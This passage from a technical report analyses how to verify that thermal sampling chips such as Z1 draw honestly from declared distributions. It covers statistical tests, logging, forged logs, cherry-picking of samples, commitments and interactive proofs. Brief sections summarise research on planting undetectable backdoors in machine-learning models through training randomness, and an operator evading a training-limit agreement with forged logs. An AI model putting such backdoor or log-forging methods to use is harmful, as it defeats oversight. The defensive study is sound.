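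The proof uses the maximum-cut problem again. Given a network and a number k, it constructs an Ising model in which any cut with at least k connections corresponds to likely configurations. It then simulates a fake chip that never returns those configurations. The fake chip matches the target exactly if the network has no such cut, but its distance from the target is almost 1 if there is one. A fast test would therefore solve maximum cut. Clamping doesn't help, because an ordinary computer can simulate the fake chip's answers to clamped queries in polynomial time.

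Z1 can't load these hard models directly because its connections only link black p-bits to white ones. On such a network, swapping the labels of every white p-bit's two values turns equal negative couplings into equal positive ones, so maximum cut is trivial. A user could still build a harder network by representing each variable with a chain of p-bits.

With a stronger form of access, the verifier can clamp any subset of the variables and sample all the rest. About n/ε queries are then enough, up to logarithmic factors, even without approximate tensorization. But the verifier must be able to compute the probability of each variable given any partial configuration. This is easy for networks without loops, while a general model again requires the partition function. A verifier that can compute these probabilities can also estimate how far off a chip is, instead of only distinguishing a perfect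 chip from a bad one. This would be more useful because real chips are never perfect, but it takes about n⁴/ε⁴ queries, or 6 × 10¹⁴ for 100 p-bits and ε = 0.02.

### Clamping half the chip at once

Amico and colleagues estimate that writing to one p-bit on Z1, whether to change its couplings or to clamp it, takes 153.6 picojoules, almost 22,000 times as much energy as an update. Clamping all but one of the 269,568 p-bits for a single query would take about 41 microjoules.

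The two-coloured wiring makes this much more efficient. Clamping all the white p-bits fixes every neighbour of every black p-bit, so the chip can answer 134,784 queries in one half-sweep. The clamp takes about 21 microjoules. Each further draw under the same clamp takes about 0.23 microjoules, nearly all of it for reading out the result, so it makes sense to take hundreds of draws before changing the pattern.

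A version of tensorization for this arrangement bounds the overall divergence by a constant times the sum of two terms, the divergence of the black half given the white half and that of the white half given the black half. Pietro Caputo and Daniel Parisi proved, in *Block factorization of the relative entropy via spatial mixing* (2020), that on regular grids the constant doesn't grow with the size of the grid if correlations fade exponentially with distance. Blanca, Caputo and colleagues note, in *Entropy decay in the Swendsen-Wang dynamics on Z^d* (2020), that on a square grid with four neighbours and equal positive couplings, correlations fade this way up to the phase transition at J = 0.44. They also proved that, under the same condition, alternating between the two colours, as Z1 does, reaches equilibrium in a number of sweeps that grows only with the logarithm of the grid's size. Z1's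 wiring is denser than this grid, so its phase transition would come at a lower J.

Clamping one colour is still weaker than making 134,784 separate queries, because the free p-bits all change together. If the verifier clamps 50 of the 100 p-bits in the opening example, the operator's rule fixes the product of the other 50, but each of them still looks like a fair coin, so checking them one at a time will reveal nothing wrong. The verifier also needs to either compare free p-bits with one another or include some queries with all but one p-bit clamped.

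The method works very well for calibration. For each p-bit, the inverse tanh of its average equals h + Σ J s, where the bias h and the 16 incoming couplings J are unknown. Seventeen suitable patterns for each colour therefore determine every parameter on the chip. With 10,000 draws per pattern, the error in each parameter would be about 0.0025 for p-bits with averages near zero. Sending all the draws over the data link assumed for Z1 would take less than two seconds. The method measures the two directions of each connection separately, so it also reveals couplings that should be equal but aren't.

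The operator can see the clamp instructions, though, so a good result says little about how the operator will run the next job.

### Reading one snapshot after half a sweep

A verifier can also test the updates of a real job without clamping anything. When Z1 redraws the black p-bits, the white ones keep their values. If the chip pauses right afterwards and sends out its state, the snapshot contains both the new black values and the inputs that produced them. The old black values are gone, but a correct update doesn't depend on them.

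For each black p-bit, the verifier computes the expected value mᵢ = tanh(hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ) and subtracts it from the observed value sᵢ. In the two-p-bit model, if the second p-bit is +1, the first has an expected value of 0.905. The difference is 0.095 if it comes out +1, which happens 95.3% of the time, and −1.905 otherwise, so the average is zero. The variance of each difference is 1 − mᵢ², and given the white values, the differences are independent. The verifier can therefore combine them:

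z = Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ) / √(Σ (1 − mᵢ²))

On a correct chip, z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the expected values are near zero, the denominator for 134,784 p-bits is about 367. A fault that raises every average by 0.01 adds about 1,348 to the sum, so z averages about 3.7. A correct chip would give a value that far from zero about once in 4,000 snapshots.

The check works at any point in a run, before or after the chip reaches equilibrium, and with unequal couplings. Correlations between sweeps don't affect it, because each new update has an expected difference of zero whatever happened before, even if the configuration barely changes. 100 snapshots therefore reduce the smallest detectable bias to 0.001. The exception is a chip clocked so fast that a p-bit's new value still depends on its previous one. To detect that, the verifier needs the p-bit's values before and after the update.

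Errors of opposite sign cancel in z, as they did in the pooled score for Z1T layers. Different weights on the differences reveal different faults, and the verifier can use any weights it calculates from the white p-bits because the weighted sum still has a mean of zero on a correct chip. The table gives the average result for one snapshot, in standard deviations. The expected values are near zero, except in the third row, where h + Σ J s is 0.5 for half of the p-bits and −0.5 for the others.

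| Fault | Plain sum | A better statistic | Its average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every average 0.01 too high | 3.7 | Plain sum | 3.7 |
| Couplings of one wiring rule all 0.01 too weak | about 0 | Weight by the sum of the four neighbours under that rule | −7.3 |
| Too much noise, equivalent to biases and couplings 5% too small | 0 | Weight by h + Σ J s | −8.1 |
| Noise shared between diagonal neighbours, with correlation 0.01 | 0 | Multiply the differences of the two p-bits | 3.7 |

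A single bad p-bit takes longer to find. If its average is off by 0.1, about 5,600 snapshots are enough to make the error stand out reliably among 269,568 p-bits, most of which vary only by chance. Transferring the snapshots for both colours takes about a tenth of a second.

The verifier also needs the values of hidden p-bits, which the host normally discards. Reading them should add little extra work on the current Z1, where, according to Amico and colleagues, a read has to go through each core (one of the chip's eight blocks) and access p-bits that the program doesn't use. They expect the next revision to reduce this overhead. The whole array also has to stop updating for the 10 microseconds that a full snapshot takes. Otherwise, the verifier will compare black p-bits with white values from a different moment, and a chip that is working correctly will fail the check.

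### What it costs to keep a log

Verdon and colleagues describe a Z1 that exchanges only biases and couplings with its host between sweeps, so any log requires extra readout. Amico and colleagues say reading the chip's state takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a sweep. The table shows what the readout adds to a job running at ten million sweeps per second if the chip pauses for each snapshot.

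| Sweeps logged | Extra energy for sampling | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Every sweep | 100 to 1,000 times the original | 105 times the original |
| One in 100 | 1 to 10 times the original | 1.05 times the original |
| One in 10,000 | 1% to 10% | 1% |
| One in a million | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.01% |

Logging one sweep in 10,000 would be practical for most jobs. It would produce about 1,000 snapshots per second, or 2.9 terabytes per chip per day. A cluster with a billion p-bits would produce nearly 11 petabytes a day, so a verifier would keep only a random selection of the snapshots. Checking a snapshot takes about two million additions and 134,784 evaluations of tanh, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds.

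The verifier should choose the moment of each snapshot at random and not announce it in advance.

### Correct updates, wrong distribution

A snapshot also gives a partial check on whether the chip has reached equilibrium. At equilibrium, the white p-bits should fit the formula given the black ones, even though the chip updated the black ones last. Suppose both p-bits in the two-p-bit model start at −1 and the chip updates the first and then the second. The second fits the formula given the first because the chip updated it last. But in runs where the second comes out +1, the first is +1 only 73% of the time, compared with 95% at equilibrium. This gap disappears as the chip runs more sweeps.

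A chip can pass this check and still sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose every coupling is 0.25 and there are no biases. The samples should form the two equal clusters described in the previous section, one mostly +1 and the other mostly −1. If the chip starts with every p-bit at +1, a p-bit with 16 neighbours stays at +1 with probability 0.9997, as the formula requires. To reach the other cluster, the chip would have to pass through configurations in which a wall separates a large +1 region from a large −1 region. On a square array of Z1's size, a straight wall across the middle cuts about 7,300 connections and raises the energy by about 3,600. This makes the configuration about exp(3,600) times less likely than the starting one, so in practice the chip will never reach the other cluster. Every update is correct and both colours pass every local check, but the total variation distance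 from the target is one half.

Clamping doesn't reveal the problem either. A clamped draw tests the chip's update rule, which is correct. The conditional probabilities in the samples also nearly match that rule, because a p-bit surrounded by +1s behaves the same way whether or not the samples include the other half of the distribution.

Gay and colleagues studied distributions made of a few clusters, each of which satisfies approximate tensorization on its own. They split the KL divergence into errors within the clusters and errors in how often each cluster occurs. Local checks limit only the errors within clusters. To test how often each cluster occurs, the verifier needs more complete samples, and the number required grows with the square root of the number of clusters. For the magnet, a dozen samples from separate runs would be enough, since a correct sampler would almost never put all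 of them on the same side. In a less regular model, the correct frequencies are hard to compute.

They also found that such distributions can be sampled quickly if the chain starts from independent samples of the correct distribution, because it then only has to mix within each cluster. The number of starting samples needed is proportional to the number of clusters divided by the permitted KL divergence. If a generative model fits its training data well, examples from that data might serve as starting points, but the verifier would then have to check where they came from.

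### Deciding whether a chain has converged

Correct updates guarantee correct samples only after the mixing time, and approximate tensorization is useful partly because it also keeps that time short. Without a guarantee of short mixing time, users of these methods rely on convergence diagnostics, starting several runs from different configurations and checking whether the averages agree. This would expose the stuck magnet if one run started at all +1 and another at all −1, but in general nobody knows which starting points would reveal a problem.

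Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient diagnostic can work for all chains. This holds even when the diagnostic is given the exact rule for each step and a correct upper limit on the mixing time, and only has to distinguish a chain that is close to equilibrium at time t from one that is still far from it at some multiple of t.

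Even so, the problem is coNP-hard if the chain can start anywhere. The proof takes a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and builds a chain that moves among all possible assignments, usually by changing one variable at a time. When the chain reaches an assignment that satisfies the formula, it almost always stays there. The chain therefore mixes after about n log n steps if no assignment satisfies the formula, but takes much longer if one does and the chain starts there. Anyone who could tell these two cases apart could decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

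For a known starting point, deciding whether a chain has converged is at least as hard as deciding whether two programs that output random strings have nearly the same output distribution. Researchers believe that this has no fast general solution. If the mixing time may be exponentially long, deciding convergence is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. All three results concern chains with arbitrary rules, so they don't show that the problem is hard for Gibbs updates on Z1's wiring.

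A challenger with great computing power could still prove to a verifier that a chain has not converged, using a game that Bhatnagar and colleagues describe. The verifier secretly flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a run of the promised length or one long enough to be certain of mixing, then shows the challenger only the final configuration. The challenger must guess which kind of run produced it. If the two distributions are identical, the challenger will be right half the time. If their total variation distance is 0.5, the best possible guess is right 75% of the time, and the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the game.

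### Promising a number of sweeps

If a contract specifies a fixed number of sweeps from a stated starting configuration, instead of an equilibrium distribution, the verifier doesn't have to check convergence. The verifier can then use a complete log to check the starting point, the number of sweeps and the probability of every update. Some planned workloads already have this form. For example, the image-generation job that Amico and colleagues use for their energy estimate runs 4,900 p-bits for 250 sweeps at each step of the program.

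The verifier can also calculate how accurate the updates must be. The KL divergence of a whole run is the sum of the average divergences of its updates, just as it is for the steps of a compiled program. An update whose average is off by a small amount δ contributes about δ²/2 if the correct average is near zero. One step of the image job has 1,225,000 updates, so a δ of at most 0.00018 keeps the step's KL divergence below 0.02 and its total variation distance below 0.1.

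At that limit, a bias shared by all p-bits shifts z by 0.2 standard deviations in the complete log of one step. The verifier would need about 400 such logs to raise the shift to 4. Neither the shift per log nor the number of logs needed depends on the number of p-bits or sweeps. If each p-bit has its own bias, some upward and some downward, the verifier can average each p-bit's errors, then square the averages and add them. This takes about 10,000 logs for this job.

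This accuracy requirement is sufficient but often stricter than necessary, because later sweeps reduce the effect of earlier errors. In the two-p-bit model with a coupling of 1, an error that adds a total variation distance of 0.001 in every sweep accumulates to at most about 0.0024. With a coupling of 3, the model mixes more slowly and the limit is 0.08. Models that mix more slowly therefore need more accurate hardware.

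A complete log of a short run can take far more energy than the run itself. Amico and colleagues estimate that one step of the image job uses 15.6 nanojoules. Reading all 4,900 p-bits after each of the 250 sweeps would use about 2,070 nanojoules, or 133 times as much. Logging only one step in 10,000 would add just 1.3% to the total energy. But a complete log has to begin with the first sweep, so the chip's operator will know from the start that the step is being logged. A surprise request in the middle of a run can capture only the later updates.

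### What a valid log proves

A log that passes every test shows that the recorded values have the right conditional probabilities, but not that the chip produced them. A correct simulator, such as the GPU version of Z1 that Extropic offers, could write logs that pass the same tests.

Forging a sparse log is much easier than doing the work it describes. An operator can make any configuration pass the snapshot test by running one correct half-sweep on it. The verifier can require successive snapshots to differ as much as they would after 10,000 sweeps, but in a weakly coupled model, 20 sweeps may be enough for them to look unrelated. Forging 1,000 snapshots per second for one Z1 would then take 5.4 billion updates per second, and the million-p-bit machine built from FPGAs performs a trillion per second. Forging a complete log is harder because the operator has to simulate every sweep. At ten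 million sweeps per second, that would take nearly three such machines for each Z1.

Forged logs are most dangerous for an agreement that limits AI training. The operator could use a cluster of sampling chips to train a forbidden model while an ordinary server generated flawless sparse logs of a protein simulation. To rule this out, the verifier would have to protect the path from the p-bits to the log, which requires access to the hardware.

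## What a correct distribution leaves to the operator's choice

Even if a chip makes every update with the right probability, its operator can still choose which samples to hand over, and may know a sample long before the customer sees it. The tests described so far detect neither, because they concern how samples arise on average. Whether this does any harm depends on what the customer needs the sample for. A contract should therefore define which sample counts as the result, as well as the distribution it should come from.

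### Drawing many samples and reporting one

In the two-p-bit model, the configuration (−1, +1) has a probability of 3.2%. An operator who prefers it can draw 20 samples and report it whenever it turns up. All 20 draws miss it with probability 0.968²⁰, or 0.52, so it will appear in 48% of the reports. In general, k independent draws raise the probability of an event from p to

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an event has probability p in each draw, the chance that at least one of k draws shows it is at most kp, the sum of the separate chances. To get a rare event half the time, the operator needs about 0.69/p draws.

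| Samples drawn per report | Event with p = 1% | Event with p = 0.01% | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 bits |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 10.0 bits |

The last column is log₂ k because a choice among k samples has at most k possible results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) warns that unverified choice among valid outputs can carry hidden information. Its defence relies on a shared seed, which a thermal chip doesn't have.

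Extra draws take very little time and energy. If samples are 250 sweeps apart, a Z1 running at a million sweeps per second can produce 1,000 samples in about a quarter of a second, and reading them all out takes less than half a millijoule. Each sample is a genuine output of the chip, and choosing one of k draws makes no configuration more than k times as likely as it should be. A verifier who sees a single report can't tell whether the operator selected that sample or drew it by chance.

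The same procedure is a normal service in other settings. Language model developers call it best-of-n, and their software draws n answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. The returned answer scores at or below a given level only if all n draws do, so if the probability of this is F for a single draw, it is Fⁿ for the returned answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the new distribution to the original, a measure of how far they differ, is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when every output is rare and no two have the same score. For a fair coin, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however many times the operator flips it.

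This divergence is also the average evidence that each report gives a verifier who knows what the operator prefers. With two draws per report, it is at most 0.19. About 36 reports at that level would make the results 1,000 times as likely under selection as under honest reporting. But an operator who selects in only one job in a thousand will hardly change the averages. If the verifier doesn't know what the operator prefers, they must again test the whole distribution to find the bias.

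An operator can even select samples without changing their overall distribution. If the operator draws one sample for each of two customers and then decides who gets which, the two samples together are exactly what an honest operator would have delivered. Only a separate test of each customer's samples could show that one customer gets better ones.

A customer who wants an average is better protected. Suppose the customer orders 10,000 samples, as in the earlier example, to estimate the probability that the first p-bit is +1, which is 0.731. An operator who repeats the whole run 1,000 times and reports the highest estimate will typically get about 0.745. This takes ten million draws and moves the result by 3.2 standard errors, a shift the customer can shrink by ordering more samples. If the operator instead makes two draws for each sample and keeps the preferred value, the estimate moves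 to 0.928 with only 20,000 draws, but a comparison with a trusted simulation would immediately reveal the change.

### Samples the operator can predict

*Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an attacker replaces a random number generator with a memory stick of random bits generated in advance. The output looks random to the user, but the attacker already knows it. The operator of a sampling chip could likewise deliver samples stored from an earlier run. No test of the distribution can detect this, even with unlimited computing power, because the samples come from the right distribution.

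An operator can get nearly the same effect without storing anything by using a cryptographic pseudo-random generator. The generator expands a short secret key into a long string of bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) describes one standard construction, which applies a keyed function to a fixed list of inputs and joins the outputs. The operator feeds the resulting numbers to digital p-bits in place of thermal noise. Anyone with the key can then calculate every sample in advance.

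Such samples pass every efficient test of the chip's output. If an efficient test could distinguish them from samples made with true randomness, someone attacking the generator could use an unknown string of bits to run the same simulated Gibbs updates and apply the test to the result. That would show whether the string was random or pseudo-random, which is supposed to be infeasible. The argument also covers clamped queries and logged snapshots, because the simulation can handle both. It doesn't apply to the linear-feedback shift registers mentioned earlier, which aren't cryptographically secure.

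The argument doesn't cover timing or power consumption. A tight deadline might rule out simulation for a job that uses a whole Z1, but not for drawing a lottery number, which takes only a few p-bits.

In 2007 the US standards agency NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, although cryptographers had noticed that its design allowed a backdoor using a secret key of this kind. Someone with the key could work out the generator's internal state from a small amount of output and predict the rest. According to Amer and colleagues, Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 confirmed that the National Security Agency had installed the backdoor on purpose. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

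Predictability matters when someone can profit from knowing the result early. A person who knows the winning number can buy the ticket, and a company that knows which accounts an auditor will inspect can tidy them up. Predictability is a longer-lasting problem for statistical agencies that add random noise to published figures to hide individual answers, as the US Census Bureau did in 2020. Anyone who learns the generator's key, even decades later, can subtract the noise.

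Customers for image generation care about the quality and variety of the pictures, not whether the operator could have calculated one beforehand. Amer and colleagues make the same point about Monte Carlo simulation, which needs numbers with the right distribution but doesn't need them to be secret. A bank that uses a sampling chip to estimate risk would not be harmed if the operator used a good pseudo-random generator, but it would be if the operator selected among the results.

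Training a model is a less obvious case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the randomness used in training can, in theory, be used to plant flaws that no efficient test can detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved a stronger result for a restricted class of networks, where the altered and honest models are so close in total variation distance that even a test with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart.

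Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it was sampled correctly, or several servers can generate it together, provided at least one of them is honest. The first and third need hardware that accepts random numbers from outside, and a thermal p-bit doesn't accept them. A verifier of a thermal chip can still control what happens to the samples after the chip draws them.

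### Committing to a batch before anyone knows the index

To commit to a sample, the operator combines it with a secret random number to calculate a short string, and sends the string to the verifier. According to Bontekoe and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the string doesn't reveal the sample, and binding, meaning that the operator can't later find a different sample that fits the same string. To open the commitment, the operator reveals the sample and the random number, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

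The operator draws m samples and sends the verifier a commitment to each. After receiving them all, the verifier picks a random index between 1 and m, and the operator opens the commitment at that index. The commitments prevent the operator from swapping a sample after learning which one will count, and they hide the samples so that the verifier can't choose one it prefers.

The random index also limits how well the operator can predict the verifier's choice. An operator who calculated the whole batch from a secret key knows all m samples, but has only a 1 in m chance of guessing which one the verifier will pick if the samples are all different. Guessing is easier if many samples are alike.

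An operator who dislikes the chosen sample could refuse to open the commitment, report a power failure, and ask for a new batch. Each restart gives the operator another draw, so allowing one raises the probability of a preferred event from p to 1 − (1 − p)². The contract should treat a failure to open the commitment as a failed check, or at least limit how often it can happen.

A larger gap is that the operator may have biased the whole batch. If an event has a probability of 1%, it will occur about 10,000 times in a million draws. The operator can fill a batch of 10,000 with those samples alone, so that every index gives the preferred result. To prevent this, the verifier can have the operator open all the other commitments too, once the index is fixed. An honest batch should contain the event about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10. If the verifier rejects any batch with more than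 140, the operator can raise the event's probability to 1.4% at most.

This limit applies only to events that the verifier checks. The operator could still bias the batch in other ways, and certifying its whole distribution would take the impractically large number of samples described earlier. Choosing randomly among the samples also doesn't correct a fault that affects every draw, such as a wrong coupling.

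For a small model, a verifier can close this gap completely. Bontekoe and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Song and others in which one party commits to a list whose entries match the target distribution, and the other party asks to see some of them. For the two-p-bit model, the list could have 1,000 entries in random order, with the four configurations appearing 644, 87, 32 and 237 times. One random entry is the sample, and opening the other 999 shows that the proportions were right. More precise probabilities require longer lists. The method needs no sampling chip, but it is impossible for large models because nobody can calculate their probabilities.

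Other people who rely on the result may worry that the verifier and the operator are colluding. They can choose the index jointly by coin flipping, a protocol that Manuel Blum introduced in the early 1980s. Each party commits to a random number from 1 to m, then everyone opens their commitments and adds the numbers, wrapping around to 1 after m. The result is uniform if at least one party picked its number at random and kept it secret until the opening. The last party to open its commitment can still work out the result first and refuse to continue, so the rule on refusals has to apply to everyone.

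### Counting every draw

The operator can rig a batch only by discarding draws, and a counter on the chip would make this detectable. The counter would go up by one at every readout, and the chip would attach the count to each sample, along with the biases and couplings in use. The contract could then require a batch to be 10,000 consecutive draws from a stated starting number, so any omitted draw would leave a gap in the numbering.

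The counter has to cover every way information about a sample can leave the chip, including partial readouts, because a single p-bit may be enough to show whether a preferred event has occurred. The contract must also name the chip in advance. Otherwise, an operator with 100 chips could run the job on all of them and report the consecutive draws from the most favourable one. The counter also needs enough digits, because at 10 microseconds per full snapshot, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about 12 hours and the operator could then reuse old numbers.

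A reliable counter that numbers each draw would prevent the operator from choosing among draws, and from choosing among whole batches if the contract fixes the starting number. It would not reveal miscalibration. It would also be useless if the operator could reset it or attach plausible counts to simulated samples, which hardware security would have to prevent.

### Generating the sample jointly

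In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that limits selection without requiring a counter on the device. It involves a client, a provider with a quantum computer and a verifier. It also needs a public record with reliable timestamps and unpredictable contents, for which they use a blockchain.

1. The client combines the latest block with an input and a session label, and derives a set of random quantum circuits from the result. Nobody could have known these circuits before the block appeared.
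2. The provider runs the circuits, measures the qubits and posts the resulting strings on the blockchain before a deadline.
3. The verifier derives the circuits again, then checks the deadline and the strings' cross-entropy score. It also searches for an earlier reply with the same input and label, and aborts if it finds one.
4. The verifier feeds the strings and a second random input into a randomness extractor, a function that turns two imperfect but independent sources into nearly uniform bits.

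The search for earlier replies prevents a client from running several sessions and presenting the best one. It works like a public draw counter, but counts only posted replies. The provider could still measure several times in private before posting, but this doesn't help because the second input stays secret until the reply is public, so the provider can't tell which strings would produce a favourable sample. If people don't trust the verifier to supply the second input, they can derive it from the block in which the reply appears.

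The protocol's guarantee holds only if the cross-entropy score is too hard to fake before the deadline, and the security proof covers only a restricted class of attackers. Checking the score also requires a lot of computation, although Yeoh and colleagues expect that it could take less than one GPU-hour if the provider responds quickly enough. Related protocols aim to reduce the trust or assumptions required. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) assures each party that the output is random even if some of the verifiers collude with the generator. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) uses commitments to test an untrusted quantum device.

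A thermal chip can't replace the quantum computer in these protocols. Amer and colleagues explain that the verifier has to set a task that a classical machine can't do in time, because a classical machine could produce its answers from a secret key. Digital p-bits can imitate a thermal chip by generating their outputs from such a key.

The protocol's basic output is uniform, but customers of a sampling chip usually want some other distribution. Yeoh and colleagues convert the uniform output to the target distribution by rejection sampling. The verifier takes a uniformly random configuration, accepts it with a probability proportional to its target probability, and otherwise tries again. The average number of attempts is M, the largest ratio between a configuration's target probability and its uniform probability. For the two-p-bit model, M is 0.644/0.25, or about 2.6. For 100 independent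 p-bits that are each +1 with probability 0.9, it is 1.8¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁵. Any error in the uniform source also grows roughly in proportion to M.

Digital p-bits avoid this overhead by turning jointly generated random numbers directly into Gibbs updates. The scheme by Bontekoe and colleagues generates privacy noise in a similar way. A client commits to its own random number, the server contributes another and signs the pair, and the client uses both to generate the noise. To draw a biased bit, the client compares a random number with a threshold, as a digital p-bit does. The client then proves that it followed the rule without revealing its data. This takes the client less than two seconds per value and the server five to seven milliseconds.

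An operator of a thermal chip can use a jointly generated number only to select among finished samples. For example, the operator could post commitments to a batch of counted draws on a blockchain, and a later block could determine which draw is used. If only the first batch posted for each job is valid, the operator can't post several batches and keep the best result. Outsiders could later check the selection and the opened samples, but they would still have to trust the chip's counter that the batch contains every draw.

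## Proofs from an operator who is not trusted

An operator knows far more about its chip than any outsider. It can draw billions of samples for every one it sends out, and it may have spent months mapping the chip's faults. A verifier could use this knowledge by asking the operator to prove its claims, as long as the verifier can reject false proofs.

The standard method is an interactive proof, in which a prover makes a claim and answers questions from a verifier with far fewer resources, who decides whether to accept. An honest prover must nearly always succeed if the claim is true, and every prover must nearly always fail if it is false. The verifier chooses its questions at random so that a dishonest prover can't prepare for them. For ordinary computations, the claim is that a program f gives the output y for the input x. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) explain in *State of the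 Art Report*, a survey of the field, that checking the proof should take much less work than running f again. They found that the resources needed to produce proofs limited the tools of the time to small computations.

A claim about a sampling chip concerns a whole distribution, of which the verifier sees only some samples.

### Questions with answers the verifier already knows

*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) began the study of proofs about distributions, in which the prover knows the distribution completely and the verifier can only draw samples. In one example, the prover numbers the N possible outcomes and claims that no two neighbouring numbers both occur. A verifier needs about √N samples to test this alone, but only a few with the prover's help. The verifier draws a sample, secretly flips a coin, and adds 1 to the sample if the coin shows heads.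 It then sends the result to the prover and asks whether it added 1. The prover can always answer correctly if the claim is true, because only one answer is possible, but if the claim is far from true, the prover sometimes has to guess and will soon guess wrong.

The verifier needs to keep its coin flips secret. If it reveals them, the number of samples it uses multiplied by the number of bits exchanged can't be much smaller than the number of samples it would need working alone. The verifier's questions can also reveal its data. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) proved in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* that if a verifier hides its samples under a strict privacy standard, secret coins no longer help in protocols with one question and one answer.

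Herman and Rothblum used secret coins to verify quantities such as entropy and support size (the number of outcomes that can occur) in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023). Suppose the operator of a 20-p-bit chip claims that it returns a quarter of the N = 1,048,576 configurations equally often and never returns the rest. The verifier prepares a list of several thousand configurations, flipping a coin for each entry to choose between a sample from the chip and a decoy, a configuration picked uniformly at random. It sends the list to the operator, who must label every entry with its probability, either 4/N or 0.

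The verifier knows which entries are decoys, so it can roughly predict the labels. A quarter of the decoys should have the label 4/N, and no chip sample should have the label 0. The verifier also draws fresh samples and counts how often they repeat chip samples on the list. If the operator's claim is true, each of those chip samples should turn up in a fresh draw with probability 4/N.

If the chip really returns half of all configurations, each with probability 2/N, half of the decoys will be possible outputs. To make that share look like a quarter, the operator has to label many of them 0. But any entry that the chip can return is a chip sample with probability 2/3, so the first false 0 will probably expose the lie. If the chip returns only an eighth of the configurations, the operator can safely label extra decoys 4/N. But each real output then has probability 8/N, so the fresh samples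 will repeat listed ones twice as often as they should. An operator might also try an uneven distribution that gives the right number of repeats. Herman and Rothblum proved that such a distribution must cover noticeably more configurations than the operator claimed, so the decoys reveal it.

The full protocol allows many different probabilities, each rounded to a narrow range. The verifier can use the labels on the chip samples to build an approximate histogram of the distribution and calculate its entropy, support size and distance from uniform. This takes about √N samples, compared with about N/log N without the operator's help. For 20 p-bits, that is about a thousand samples instead of tens of thousands, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

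For a sampling chip, a verified entropy would supply what the earlier mean-energy test lacked, but the verifier would still need the correct mean energy and entropy for comparison.

*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* extends these methods to quantities that depend on which outcome has which probability. The 2024 paper's protocol relies on hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument instead of a proof, because an operator with unlimited computing power could cheat.

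### Why large chips remain out of reach

A chip with n p-bits has N = 2ⁿ configurations, so √N still doubles with every two extra p-bits. For 100 p-bits, √N is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Drawing that many samples at 50 million per second would take about 260 days, and the verifier would have to send the operator some 14 petabytes of configurations to label. An honest operator needs about N samples, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, to learn the probabilities, which would take 800 trillion years at the same speed. Even that improves on Herman and Rothblum's 2022 protocol, in which the honest operator's running time grew faster than any fixed power of N.

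No protocol can avoid taking about √N samples. Suppose one chip returns all N configurations equally often, and another returns only an unknown half of them. It typically takes about √N draws for any configuration to appear twice. Until then, the verifier cannot tell the two chips' samples apart, and the operator of the second chip can answer every question as if it had the first.

A prover doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to test whether a chip has one given distribution, such as the Boltzmann distribution of a declared Ising model. Chiesa and Gur point out that a proof can only identify which of the permitted distributions the chip has. If only one is permitted, the verifier already knows it and can write an honest operator's proof itself. This argument applies only to samples, not to computing time. Writing the proof for an Ising model might require the partition function, so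 an operator could still save the verifier a lot of calculation.

*Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples by giving the verifier a stronger kind of access. The verifier can name two configurations and receive one of them at random, in proportion to their probabilities. With an untrusted prover's help, the number of samples and queries grows only as a power of log N, but the messages still contain about √N configurations.

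As with the partition function, the difficulty is that ratios of probabilities don't reveal the probabilities themselves. An operator who multiplies every claimed probability by the same factor leaves all the ratios correct. For example, if one chip returns a thousand configurations equally often and another returns a million equally often, the probabilities of any two outputs from the same chip have a ratio of 1. Biswas and colleagues therefore make the prover establish the actual probability of certain configurations, which requires the long messages.

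A sampling chip can't answer most of these queries directly either. Clamping all p-bits but one restricts it to two configurations that differ only in that p-bit. But two random configurations of 100 p-bits differ in about 50 places, and clamping the p-bits that match leaves about 2⁵⁰ possible results.

### Proving that two distributions differ

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the number of samples to a constant by having the prover show that a distribution is far from uniform, or from some other reference distribution, instead of showing that it matches. The motivating example is data sellers who want to convince a buyer that their data contain something more interesting than noise without revealing much of the data.

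The verifier flips a secret coin and sends the prover either a sample from the unknown distribution or one from the reference distribution. The prover has to say which it was. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is d, the best possible strategy succeeds with probability

1/2 + d/2

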